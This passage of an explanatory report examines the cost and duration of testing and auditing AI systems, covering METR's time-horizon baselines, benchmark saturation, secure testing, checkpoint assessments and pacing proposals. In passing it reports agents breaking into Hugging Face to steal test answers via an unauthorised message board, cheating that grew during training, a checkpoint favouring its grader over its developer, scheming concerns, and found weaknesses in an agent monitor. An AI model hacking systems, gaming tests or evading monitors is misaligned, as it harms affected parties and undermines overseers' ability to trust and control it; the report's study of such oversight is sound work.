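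*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that works through a company's ordinary paid interface. The method's estimates agreed closely with direct sampling in every case where the researchers tried both. They did not validate it for much rarer failures, where testers most need a substitute for sampling.

Another approach is to divide a failure into steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies agents that must pass certain milestones before they can do serious harm. For example, an agent might have to obtain a password before it could leak a company's files. If it never obtains the password in 370 runs, and never leaks the files in another 370 runs that start with the password, a tester can put the probability of each step below 1% and their product below 1 in 10,000. That takes 740 runs instead of 30,000. The calculation assumes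 that an agent placed halfway through a task behaves like one that got there unaided. It also assumes that every leak requires the password, so the tests don't cover a route that nobody thought of.

Testers can also search for failures directly, by acting as attackers or using software to improve prompts automatically. One success disproves a claim that a failure never happens, often at low cost. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. Jones and colleagues note that direct searches can miss failures by exploring the wrong kinds of input, and can also find failures too rare to occur in practice. A developer who treats an unsuccessful search as evidence of safety assumes that the testers searched at least as well as future attackers will.

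Developers usually begin with some evidence, and what they already know could in principle replace some testing. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much this prior knowledge would have to contribute. In one example, an observer who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failure wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

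A good record with earlier products is only modest evidence that a new product will rarely fail. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other information should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11 in 12. Anyone who relies on that record must also assume that the new product resembles the old ones in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure that resemblance, even for ordinary software.

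Designers can instead require less reliability from any single part. A 1991 draft of British guidelines for nuclear plants told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed greater safety had to get it from separate protection. Testing can sometimes verify targets of this size. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. An AI developer could likewise combine a model that usually refuses dangerous requests with a filter and human approval. The estimated failure rate for the whole system is reliable only if the layers rarely fail together, and a prompt that deceives the model may also get past the filter.

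Developers who can't afford enough test runs can get more from real use by releasing a system in stages. They offer it to a small group, watch for failures and expand access if few occur. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies of this kind for driverless cars, along with regulations designed to change as evidence accumulates. Jones and colleagues suggest estimating how likely real prompts are to produce a failure, and tracking the highest of these probabilities to forecast how much longer a release can continue at low risk.

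Gradual release assumes that early users resemble later ones, that somebody notices failures, and that the first failure is small enough to recover from. Each expansion also has to be modest, because Littlewood and Strigini's formula implies that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a million uses without a failure give only a 1 in 11 chance that the next ten million will also be free of failures. Gradual release also shifts part of the burden of testing from the developer to its early users and to bystanders, such as the pedestrians who shared the road with Waymo's cars.

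## What does it cost to create and run tests of current AI systems?

Most published tests of AI systems measure what a system can do. They take hundreds or thousands of runs, far fewer than the millions that testers may need to show that a failure is very rare. One pass through a demanding benchmark costs roughly $2,000 to $10,000. Preparing the tasks can cost much more, especially when testers pay skilled people to attempt them first. The tasks also go out of date as AI systems improve.

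### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon measurements are a good example of where the money goes, because METR has to know how long each task takes a person before it can estimate a time horizon.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can grade them. To measure how long the tasks take people, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and try to finish as quickly as possible. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean.

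METR then connects the AI model to a harness, adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, and launches six runs on each task in the main set, about 1,000 in all. Software and staff look for runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several people review the suspicious ones. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If *H* is the agent's time horizon, and *β* describes how sharply its performance falls as tasks get longer, its chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

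1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)<sup>*β*</sup>).

When *t* equals *H*, the chance of success is one half. METR needs both successes and failures to place the curve. If an agent completes nearly every task, a time horizon of 60 hours may fit the results about as well as one of 20 hours.

METR's original study, published in March 2025, drew on 2,529 hours of human baselines. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour. At that rate, those hours would cost about $126,000. Running an agent can be cheap by comparison. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of chips for one pass through METR's RE-Bench at $140 to $840. The 71 expert attempts behind that test, at up to eight hours each, would cost as much as $28,000 in wages at METR's minimum rate.

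### Why the cost grows with capability

Testing a more capable agent requires longer tasks, because it no longer fails the short ones. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The longer tasks made the results more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*.

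Yet METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 long tasks, one fewer than before the expansion, and estimated the rest. Estimating saved a lot of money but made the results for the best models less reliable. If the estimates for long tasks were double the true times, the measured time horizon of an agent near the top of the range could also be up to double the true value.

Much of the enlarged collection was too easy for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR researcher Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

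Agents have kept improving since then. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents able to complete tasks that would take people weeks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Suppose that METR wanted 30 new tasks that each take a person 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. One attempt at one task would cost $8,000 at the minimum rate. Three attempts at each would cost

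30 × 3 × 160 × $50 = $720,000.

If half the attempts failed, METR would need six attempts at each task to time three successful ones, and the cost would rise to about $1.4 million. Even the lower estimate is based on 14,400 hours of work, nearly six times as much as the original study used. Neither estimate includes writing the tasks, building the graders or checking that the tasks are solvable.

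The real price would probably be higher, because few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs, and $50 an hour may not persuade them. Lee doubts that METR could find enough people at all.

METR estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If testers lengthen their tasks at the same pace, the cost of each human attempt grows about sevenfold a year. Cheaper computing alone won't reduce this cost, because it comes from hiring programmers, which is much more expensive than copying AI models.

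Testers can avoid some of the cost by choosing tasks that people have already worked on. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR experiment based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

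This was much cheaper than paying people to repeat the work, but METR stressed that the figure was very uncertain. Few tasks have such a detailed public history, and those that do may appear in AI models' training data. Running the agents also cost more than in an ordinary benchmark, with a budget of up to $10,000. If every attempt cost that much, six runs on each of 30 such tasks would cost $1.8 million for one model, more than the human baselines in the example above.

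### Saturation as depreciation

The cost of creating a benchmark can be spread over the years in which it remains useful. That period ends when the benchmark is saturated, meaning that leading models all score near the maximum. MMLU, a set of questions on subjects from history to genetics, remained useful for about four years. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when researchers published the test in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% by answering correctly. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and Lee notes that the differences within that range could be random noise.

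Humanity's Last Exam, one of the harder tests that followed, is losing its usefulness faster. The best score was about 13% when the test was released in early 2025 and 44.7% by April 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, though that model used tools.

The $720,000 set of human baselines would depreciate quickly as well. Suppose it can distinguish between agents with time horizons from 40 to 160 hours. If time horizons double every 131 days, the best agents would cross that range in 262 days, and the baselines would lose about $2,700 in value each day. If METR tested 20 models in that time, the baselines would cost $36,000 per model. The next set would need tasks four times as long, so the same number of attempts would cost $2.9 million.

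This calculation treats the old set as worthless at the end, which understates its value. The set may still be able to measure small models and cheaper versions of large ones for years, and a saturated test remains useful for checking that an update hasn't damaged an old skill. But the old set is nearly useless for measuring how capable the newest models are, which is what frontier developers and governments most want to know.

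Tests need repairs even before they saturate. When METR expanded its collection of test tasks, it removed 15 of the 170 existing ones and updated another 53, together 40% of the original set. Typical problems were confusing instructions, scoring errors and shortcuts that let an agent pass without doing the work. Some of the updates changed only the estimate of how long people take to complete the task.

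When a test changes, testers have to run older models again to compare them with new ones. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. Most of the difference came from the new mix of tasks and from chance, so a tester who saved money by comparing new results with old scores could have mistaken a change in the test for progress in AI.

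### The cost of secrecy

A test can also lose its value in a day if someone publishes the answers, since developers collect much of their training data from the internet. METR keeps some of its tasks private for this reason. When it tests a model whose weights are public, it has to find a company that will run the model without recording the tasks.

Secrecy is especially expensive in tests of hacking. A model may already have read about any published software flaw, so testing whether it can find or exploit a new one requires a flaw that nobody has made public. Such flaws sell for about $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a modest set of ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million. The set becomes less useful once the software's makers learn of the flaws and fix them, including when the tester responsibly reports them.

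Developers also have secrets, including the weights of unreleased models. AVERI, a non-profit founded by the auditing researcher Miles Brundage, has piloted double-blind testing, in which the developer cannot see the tester's questions and the tester cannot see the developer's model. The pilot required legal work and code review in addition to the test itself. Lawyers have to settle who may see the results and what happens if something leaks. Engineers have to read the code that brings the questions and the model together, since a mistake there could expose either one.

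Setting up a double-blind test costs about the same whether the test contains a hundred questions or ten thousand. The first such test between two organisations is likely to be the most expensive, because later ones can reuse the contract and much of the code. Small testers may never run enough tests with one developer to benefit.

### What one pass costs

Most of the cost of running an existing test comes from using AI models and chips. The table lists prices collected in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* and what each test would cost if testers repeated it eight times.

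| Test | What the price covers | One pass | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all | $40,000 | $320,000 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 machine-learning papers, with grading | $9,500 | $76,000 |
| MLE-bench | One agent in 75 machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours for each | $5,500 | $44,000 |
| The Well | One new model design on 16 physics datasets | $2,400 | $19,200 |

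The prices for PaperBench and MLE-bench come from tests of o1 and o1-preview, OpenAI models from 2024. Testing a current agent could cost more or less, depending on the price of its tokens and how many it uses. Even with a very cheap model, each pass of MLE-bench would still take 1,800 hours of chip time, worth about $2,700. Halving the price of tokens would reduce the total cost by only a quarter.

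The cost of running a single benchmark can vary widely. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a pass through GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829. Part of the difference comes from model prices, since Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents. The harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, also affects the cost, because one harness may let an agent retry and reread its work many times while another stops it early. A separate $22,000 study by the Exgentic project found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent set-ups on identical tasks.

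Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better score. On a test of web browsing, one agent cost $1,577 to run and completed 40% of tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do may therefore have to pay to test it with several harnesses, though a company that has already chosen its harness needs to test only that one.

### What repeats can and can't improve

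Because agents perform inconsistently, many testers run each task several times. The value of these repeats depends on what the testers want to know. Suppose that a test has *m* tasks and the agent attempts each one *k* times. The variance of its average score, which measures how much the score would move if testers drew new tasks and ran everything again, is

(*B* + *W*/*k*) / *m*.

Here *B* is the variance in the agent's success rate from task to task, and *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Repeating each task reduces only the part that comes from *W*, while adding tasks reduces both parts.

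For example, METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed group, *B* is 1/6 and *W* is 1/12. A test with 30 such tasks and one attempt at each would have a standard error, or typical error, of 9.1 percentage points. Eight attempts at each task would reduce it only to 7.7 points. Spending the same money on single attempts at 240 different tasks would reduce it to 3.2 points.

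Repeats, however, don't require anyone to write those extra 210 tasks or pay for their baselines. They are also more useful when testers compare two agents on the same tasks, because both agents face the same mix of easy and hard ones. Only repeats can measure consistency, which matters to a business that wants an agent to handle the same kind of request correctly every time.

More runs can't correct a faulty test. On τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks. On two other benchmarks, problems with the test environment affected roughly 40% of runs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team has paused its tests of new models to work on reliability. A tester facing such problems may gain more from a few days of reading transcripts than from running the test seven more times.

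### Why testers can shorten question sets but not agent tests

Testers can make some benchmarks much cheaper by running only a small part of each. HELM, a large set of tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. Perlitz and colleagues later found that they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. At the same prices, the shorter version would have cost roughly $500 to $1,000.

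Large question sets contain a lot of repetition. If every model answers a question correctly, the question does nothing to separate them, and two questions that the same models get right are nearly interchangeable. A method called tinyBenchmarks uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. In a common version, a model with ability *θ* has a chance of

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

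of answering a question correctly, where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Once researchers have estimated these values from earlier models' answers, they can choose a small set that represents the rest. With 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, tinyBenchmarks estimated scores with an error of about 2%.

Agent tests can't be shortened nearly as much. PaperBench has only 20 papers, so shortening it a hundredfold would leave a fifth of one. Each task also takes many steps, and a small early difference can change the result, so a score based on a few runs depends heavily on chance. The best method in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* keeps only the tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. It cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while keeping agents in roughly the same order. The same saving would reduce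 the cost of the $40,000 leaderboard to between $11,000 and $20,000.

No general method works for tests such as The Well, in which the tester has to train a model before judging it.

Even a shortened test that works well measures less than the full test. Ranking models requires only the tasks on which they differ, but safety testers often care about tasks that nearly every model handles the same way, such as refusing to help with a weapon. Even a hundred refusals in a row can't rule out a failure rate of 2%. The filter for agents also removes tasks that every earlier agent failed, which are the tasks where a dangerous new skill would first appear.

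Testers can also save money by simplifying a test or sharing its records. Because many groups couldn't afford the full PaperBench test, OpenAI made a version that grades an agent's code without running it, which lowers the cost from $9,500 to about $4,200. This version doesn't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results. Sharing the complete records of each run loses less information. If a university publishes the transcripts from a test, an auditor examining the same model can start from them and spend the money on new tasks. But the auditor has to trust the university's work, and the records are of little use after the developer changes the model.

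### Investigating an incident

Some checks begin only after an incident, and their cost depends on how much the AI system did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI platform, to steal the answers to a test. They took about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agents had coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

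Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied, on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

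The credits were worth ten times the cost of the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard. If all three investigators had worked eight-hour days at $200 an hour, their pay would have come to about $29,000, or 7% of the value of the credits. Most of the money in this investigation went on computing, whereas nearly all of the money in METR's human baselines goes to people.

A longer inquiry would cost more per day. METR has estimated that a two-month investigation would cost more than $10 million, or about $170,000 a day, compared with $67,000 a day in credits for the short one. The estimate is plausible given what OpenAI spent on its own inquiry. Forlini (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that the company used 3 million hours of chip time. At $2.50 an hour, a typical price for renting a high-end chip, this would cost $7.5 million. OpenAI may pay less for its own computing,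 but it also had to pay its staff and couldn't use those chips for anything else.

Other close inspections cost far less. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in the software OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. At $200 an hour, their six person-weeks of work would cost $48,000. The two investigators could stop once they had found enough weaknesses to be useful, while people investigating an incident need to explain what happened and look for anything the agents may have concealed.

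### How testing compares with training

The Well has the highest ratio of testing cost to training cost among these examples. One training run costs about $30, and a full test of a new model design takes 80 runs, for a total of $2,400.

A $9,500 pass through PaperBench costs less than 0.02% of a $50 million training run. But one benchmark is a poor measure of a developer's testing, so a large programme is a fairer comparison. Suppose a developer chooses 20 tests as expensive as PaperBench and runs each one eight times on each of ten versions of a model. That would cost $15.2 million. Adding $1.4 million for a new set of human baselines and $10 million for a two-month investigation brings the total to about $27 million.

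The programme would be a serious expense for a developer whose training run cost $50 million, adding more than half that amount. But the most advanced developers now spend far more than $50 million on building their systems. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, and the programme would cost about 5% of that. It would cost less than 0.3% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, although Anthropic's figure includes serving customers.

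The budgets of outside testers are also small compared with spending on training. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main areas of work: measuring capabilities, assessing risks and studying ways to monitor AI systems. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. This money will pay for work on many companies' models and for research other than testing, yet it is only about a seventh of what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024. AI companies also give METR free computing, so the full cost of its work is higher than its budget, but probably still less than OpenAI's training spending.

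The kinds of testing that developers and outside groups do now therefore do not cost more than training a frontier model. Testing could cost more than training if someone demanded statistical proof that an agent almost never fails at long tasks, which could cost more than $1 billion.

For small models and products built on existing ones, the claim is often true. The $10,000 that DeepSeek reportedly spent on fine-tuning would cover a single pass through PaperBench, and eight passes would cost more than $70,000. Few small developers need PaperBench, but the tests they do need can be expensive too. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer medical questions might ask three doctors to mark each of 500 answers. If each doctor spends five minutes on an answer and charges $150 an hour, the marking costs $18,750, nearly twice what DeepSeek reportedly spent on fine-tuning.

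Including salaries can reverse that result. If an engineer spent three months on the product at a cost of $40,000, building it cost $50,000 in total, and one round of marking adds less than 40% to that. By the third round, testing has cost more than building. A company that changes its model every month and asks the doctors back each time would reach that point within three months. A company whose chatbot suggests recipes could reasonably spend almost nothing on testing, by using a cheap public benchmark and having an employee try the product for an afternoon.

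## Why can testing take longer than development?

A company that asks doctors to grade its chatbot's answers has to wait for them as well as pay them. It can rent more chips and run a thousand automated tests at once, but the doctors still need five minutes for each answer and have to fit the work around their patients. As AI tools speed up the rest of development, slow steps like this take up a growing share of the total time.

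### When only building gets faster

Suppose that a team spends six months building a system and two months testing it, so testing takes 25% of the cycle. If AI tools let the team build four times as fast and testing takes as long as before, testing takes 57% of the new cycle. In general, if building takes *B* months and becomes *s* times faster, while testing still takes *T* months, testing's share is

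*T* / (*B*/*s* + *T*).

| Speed of building | Building | Testing | Whole cycle | Testing's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 6 months | 2 months | 8 months | 25% |
| 2 times faster | 3 months | 2 months | 5 months | 40% |
| 4 times faster | 1.5 months | 2 months | 3.5 months | 57% |
| 10 times faster | 0.6 months | 2 months | 2.6 months | 77% |

In this example, testing takes longer than building once building is more than three times faster. Even if building took no time, the team would need two months per cycle for testing. To keep testing at 25% of the cycle after building became four times faster, a manager would have to finish it in two weeks.

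METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of how much development has sped up. Its main finding, as summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance probably accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

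The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers the central estimate to 1.4 times. If building times fell by the same factors, testing would take 40% of the cycle at the original central estimate and between 27% and 49% across the range. But METR measured how fast the models improve, and Anthropic may be using the extra speed to build better models rather than to finish sooner. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so the estimate is a poor guide to progress on work that people have to judge, which is usually the slowest to test.

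### What more computing can't speed up

Extra chips help most with automated tests. If each of MLE-bench's 75 competitions takes 24 hours, a full pass would take 75 days on one chip and one day on 75 chips. Adding more chips would not make it any faster, because an agent has to take the steps of each attempt in order.

Human baselines also take a minimum amount of time, and it is much longer. A 160-hour task occupies a full-time programmer for four weeks, however much the testers pay. If 30 programmers each attempted three such tasks, they would need 12 weeks, nearly two-thirds of the time in which METR expects agents' time horizons to double.

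Trials with human participants are slow for similar reasons. To find out whether a model makes people better at a job, or helps a novice do something dangerous, researchers have to recruit volunteers, randomly assign them to work with or without it, and give them time to do the work. Recruitment gets harder as AI improves. People who expect it to save them hours may decline to take part if they might have to work without it, or may withhold the tasks where it would help most, and the trial then understates the model's effect.

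Some effects also take time to appear. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover social harms such as addiction to AI. Studying whether people come to depend on a chatbot after six months of use takes at least six months. Recruiting more people would make the result more precise but wouldn't shorten the study, and a company that replaces its model every two months would have replaced it three times by the end.

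Expert judgement is limited by how many experts there are and how much time the company's staff can give them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. He also thinks an audit team needs a specialist for every role on the development team. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews. Doubling the team would probably have cut the time by less than half, because newcomers have to learn how the company works and everyone needs time with the same engineers.

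Negotiating access to a model can take longer than testing it. In AVERI's double-blind pilot, which tested a Google model, encryption added less than 5% to the computing, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a research digest. In an earlier demonstration with a much smaller model, the secure computation took just over a minute.

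The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in lasted six days, but the investigators agreed its scope with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and published their findings four weeks later, on 26 August. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training, so anyone who wanted to examine that would have had to negotiate again.

### How long testers get

Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model, and the company limits how much they can use it. If the limit allows ten runs at a time, 1,000 two-hour runs take 200 hours, or more than eight days. Without a limit, all the runs could finish in two hours. A company could remove this delay by giving testers more computing power, unlike the delay from a four-week human baseline.

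Axios did not say how many testers had this experience, but similar complaints had appeared more than a year earlier. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a forthcoming model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. That could well be true of standard tests, but one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

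Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. Testers who complain too loudly may not get access to the next model.

Even testers with unusually good access can finish late. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the best agents' time horizons would have grown by about 80% in that time. Anthropic may have heard the reviewers' opinion before the public did.

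### Testing earlier and more often

Developers can save time by letting testers start before the model is finished. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a proposal from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, notes that each day spent testing a finished model can delay its release. Apollo wants outsiders to examine the post-training stage while it is under way, and does not expect this to slow releases. If the team in the example built four times as fast, moving one of its two months of testing into the building stage would cut its cycle from 3.5 months to 2.5.

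Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A model might show signs of scheming halfway through training and conceal them by the end. Apollo considers this likely but is very uncertain. It has shown that intermediate versions of a model can behave differently from later ones. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that, in one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint of an OpenAI model sided with its grader against its developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint. The problem became easier to see as training went on, so this experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to hide it.

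The proposal has three levels of access:

- **Checkpoint tests.** Outsiders test intermediate versions of the model, or send tests for the developer to run.
- **Data inspections.** They examine the examples, tasks and rewards used in training.
- **Process reviews.** They read the developer's record of what it noticed during training and what it changed in response.

Deeper levels of access expose valuable secrets. A developer can protect a large dataset by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them. But an algorithmic idea may fit in a sentence, and a tester who has read it can't forget it. Apollo suggests practising on old training runs, or on the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints.

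Early testing adds to the cost, since testing ten checkpoints takes about ten times as much computing as testing one, and the finished model still needs its own tests. Apollo plans to run the early tests itself, so it stands to gain if developers adopt them.

Testing early could also prevent harm, which is a stronger reason to do it than saving time. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that a capable model with bad goals could do harm during training or internal tests, before any release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI later found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that further training had reinforced it. Someone who noticed this at the time might have been able to intervene, though OpenAI found the pattern with the benefit of hindsight.

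Outsiders can also review a developer's tests instead of repeating them. OpenAI chose outside review for some large worst-case experiments because few groups outside the major AI companies had the equipment and expertise to run them. The reviewers pointed out gaps in the evidence, which OpenAI then addressed. A review can expose a badly designed test, but it is less likely to catch results the company recorded wrongly or left out.

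For AI systems that keep changing after release, Brundage and colleagues propose matching how often each thing is checked to how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture periodically, review major changes such as a new model or a serious incident when they happen, and use software to monitor fast-changing behaviour continuously. They would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stopped being true.

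Expiry dates for audits would stop a company from advertising an audit of a product it no longer sells, and would also require someone to pay for a new audit. If an audit takes eight weeks and the company changes its model every six, the findings lapse before the auditors can publish them. Continuous monitoring avoids that problem, but it requires permanent access to the company's systems and detects many failures only after they have begun.

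### Waiting before building the next model

A company can also slow development down. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he outlined a law to bring this about. He recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic will wait 14 days and may extend that period. It has also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards.

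The wait is meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow, but testers could also use the time. A 60-day wait would cover the whole testing stage in the example, and a 14-day wait would cover less than a quarter of it. Neither would help testers much without access to the model.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays would be this short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The estimates suggest that his rule would delay superintelligence by much less than that, though they depend on assumptions about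 automated research that nobody has been able to test. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop.

One argument against delaying a release is the lost revenue. Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion of extra profit over the year before a rival overtakes it. If testing delays its release by 60 days and the rival's date doesn't change, the company loses about $160 million, six times the cost of the $27 million testing programme described earlier. It could reasonably pay testers much more to finish sooner. Amodei's wait would cost less, because the company could still sell the model to customers while its use in research was restricted.

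Investors don't always punish a delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its waiting period and postponed training, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks.

A more serious objection is that rivals may not wait. At METR's estimated rate of progress, a company that fell 60 days behind an equal competitor would have agents with time horizons about 27% shorter, or about 7% shorter if it fell 14 days behind. A careful company could lose customers and influence to a careless one, and the public might end up using the less thoroughly tested model. Amodei wants a law partly because it would make American competitors wait too.

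An American law would not bind developers in China. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's answer is that the United States has other ways to hold them back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz criticises much of Amodei's essay but agrees with him on this. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

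Delay also harms people who would benefit from better AI. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, even a two-month delay would make them come too late for some patients. That is a reason to keep waiting periods short and to have testers ready when those periods begin.

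## Does cheaper AI make checking cheaper?

Testers could work faster, and perhaps for less money, if AI systems did more of the checking. This matters most for the narrowest version of the claim that testing costs more than building, which is that a single piece of AI work costs more to check than to produce. The price of producing such work keeps falling, so if people still have to check it at their usual rates, checking will eventually account for nearly all of the cost.

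### The cost of making and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this argument into an economic model that compares two costs for every task people do at work. The first is the cost of automating the task. If *i* is the task's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* combines the computing power and knowledge that AI systems can draw on, the simplest version of the model sets

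*c*<sub>A</sub> = *i* / *K*.

A firm uses AI for a task when automating it costs less than *w*, the wage cost of having a person do it. Doubling *K* halves the cost of automating each task, so firms automate harder tasks as *K* grows.

The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

*c*<sub>H</sub> = *w* × *t* / *S*.

Here *t* is how long a mistake takes to show, and *S* is the checker's experience. A compiler reports some programming errors within milliseconds, while a bad investment in a start-up may take years to fail. The model includes the whole delay in the cost, because somebody remains responsible for the work until any faults appear. Experienced checkers can often spot a fault without waiting, which lowers the cost, but they also charge more. A checker who is twice as fast as a colleague but charges three times as much per hour costs 50% more per check.

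Checking is affordable if it costs less than the most anyone would pay for it. The two comparisons sort all tasks into four zones, shown here with made-up percentages.

| | People can afford to check the result | People can't afford to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe industrial zone: 40% of tasks | Runaway risk zone: 20% |
| **A person is cheaper than AI** | Human artisan zone: 10% | Pure tacit zone: 30% |

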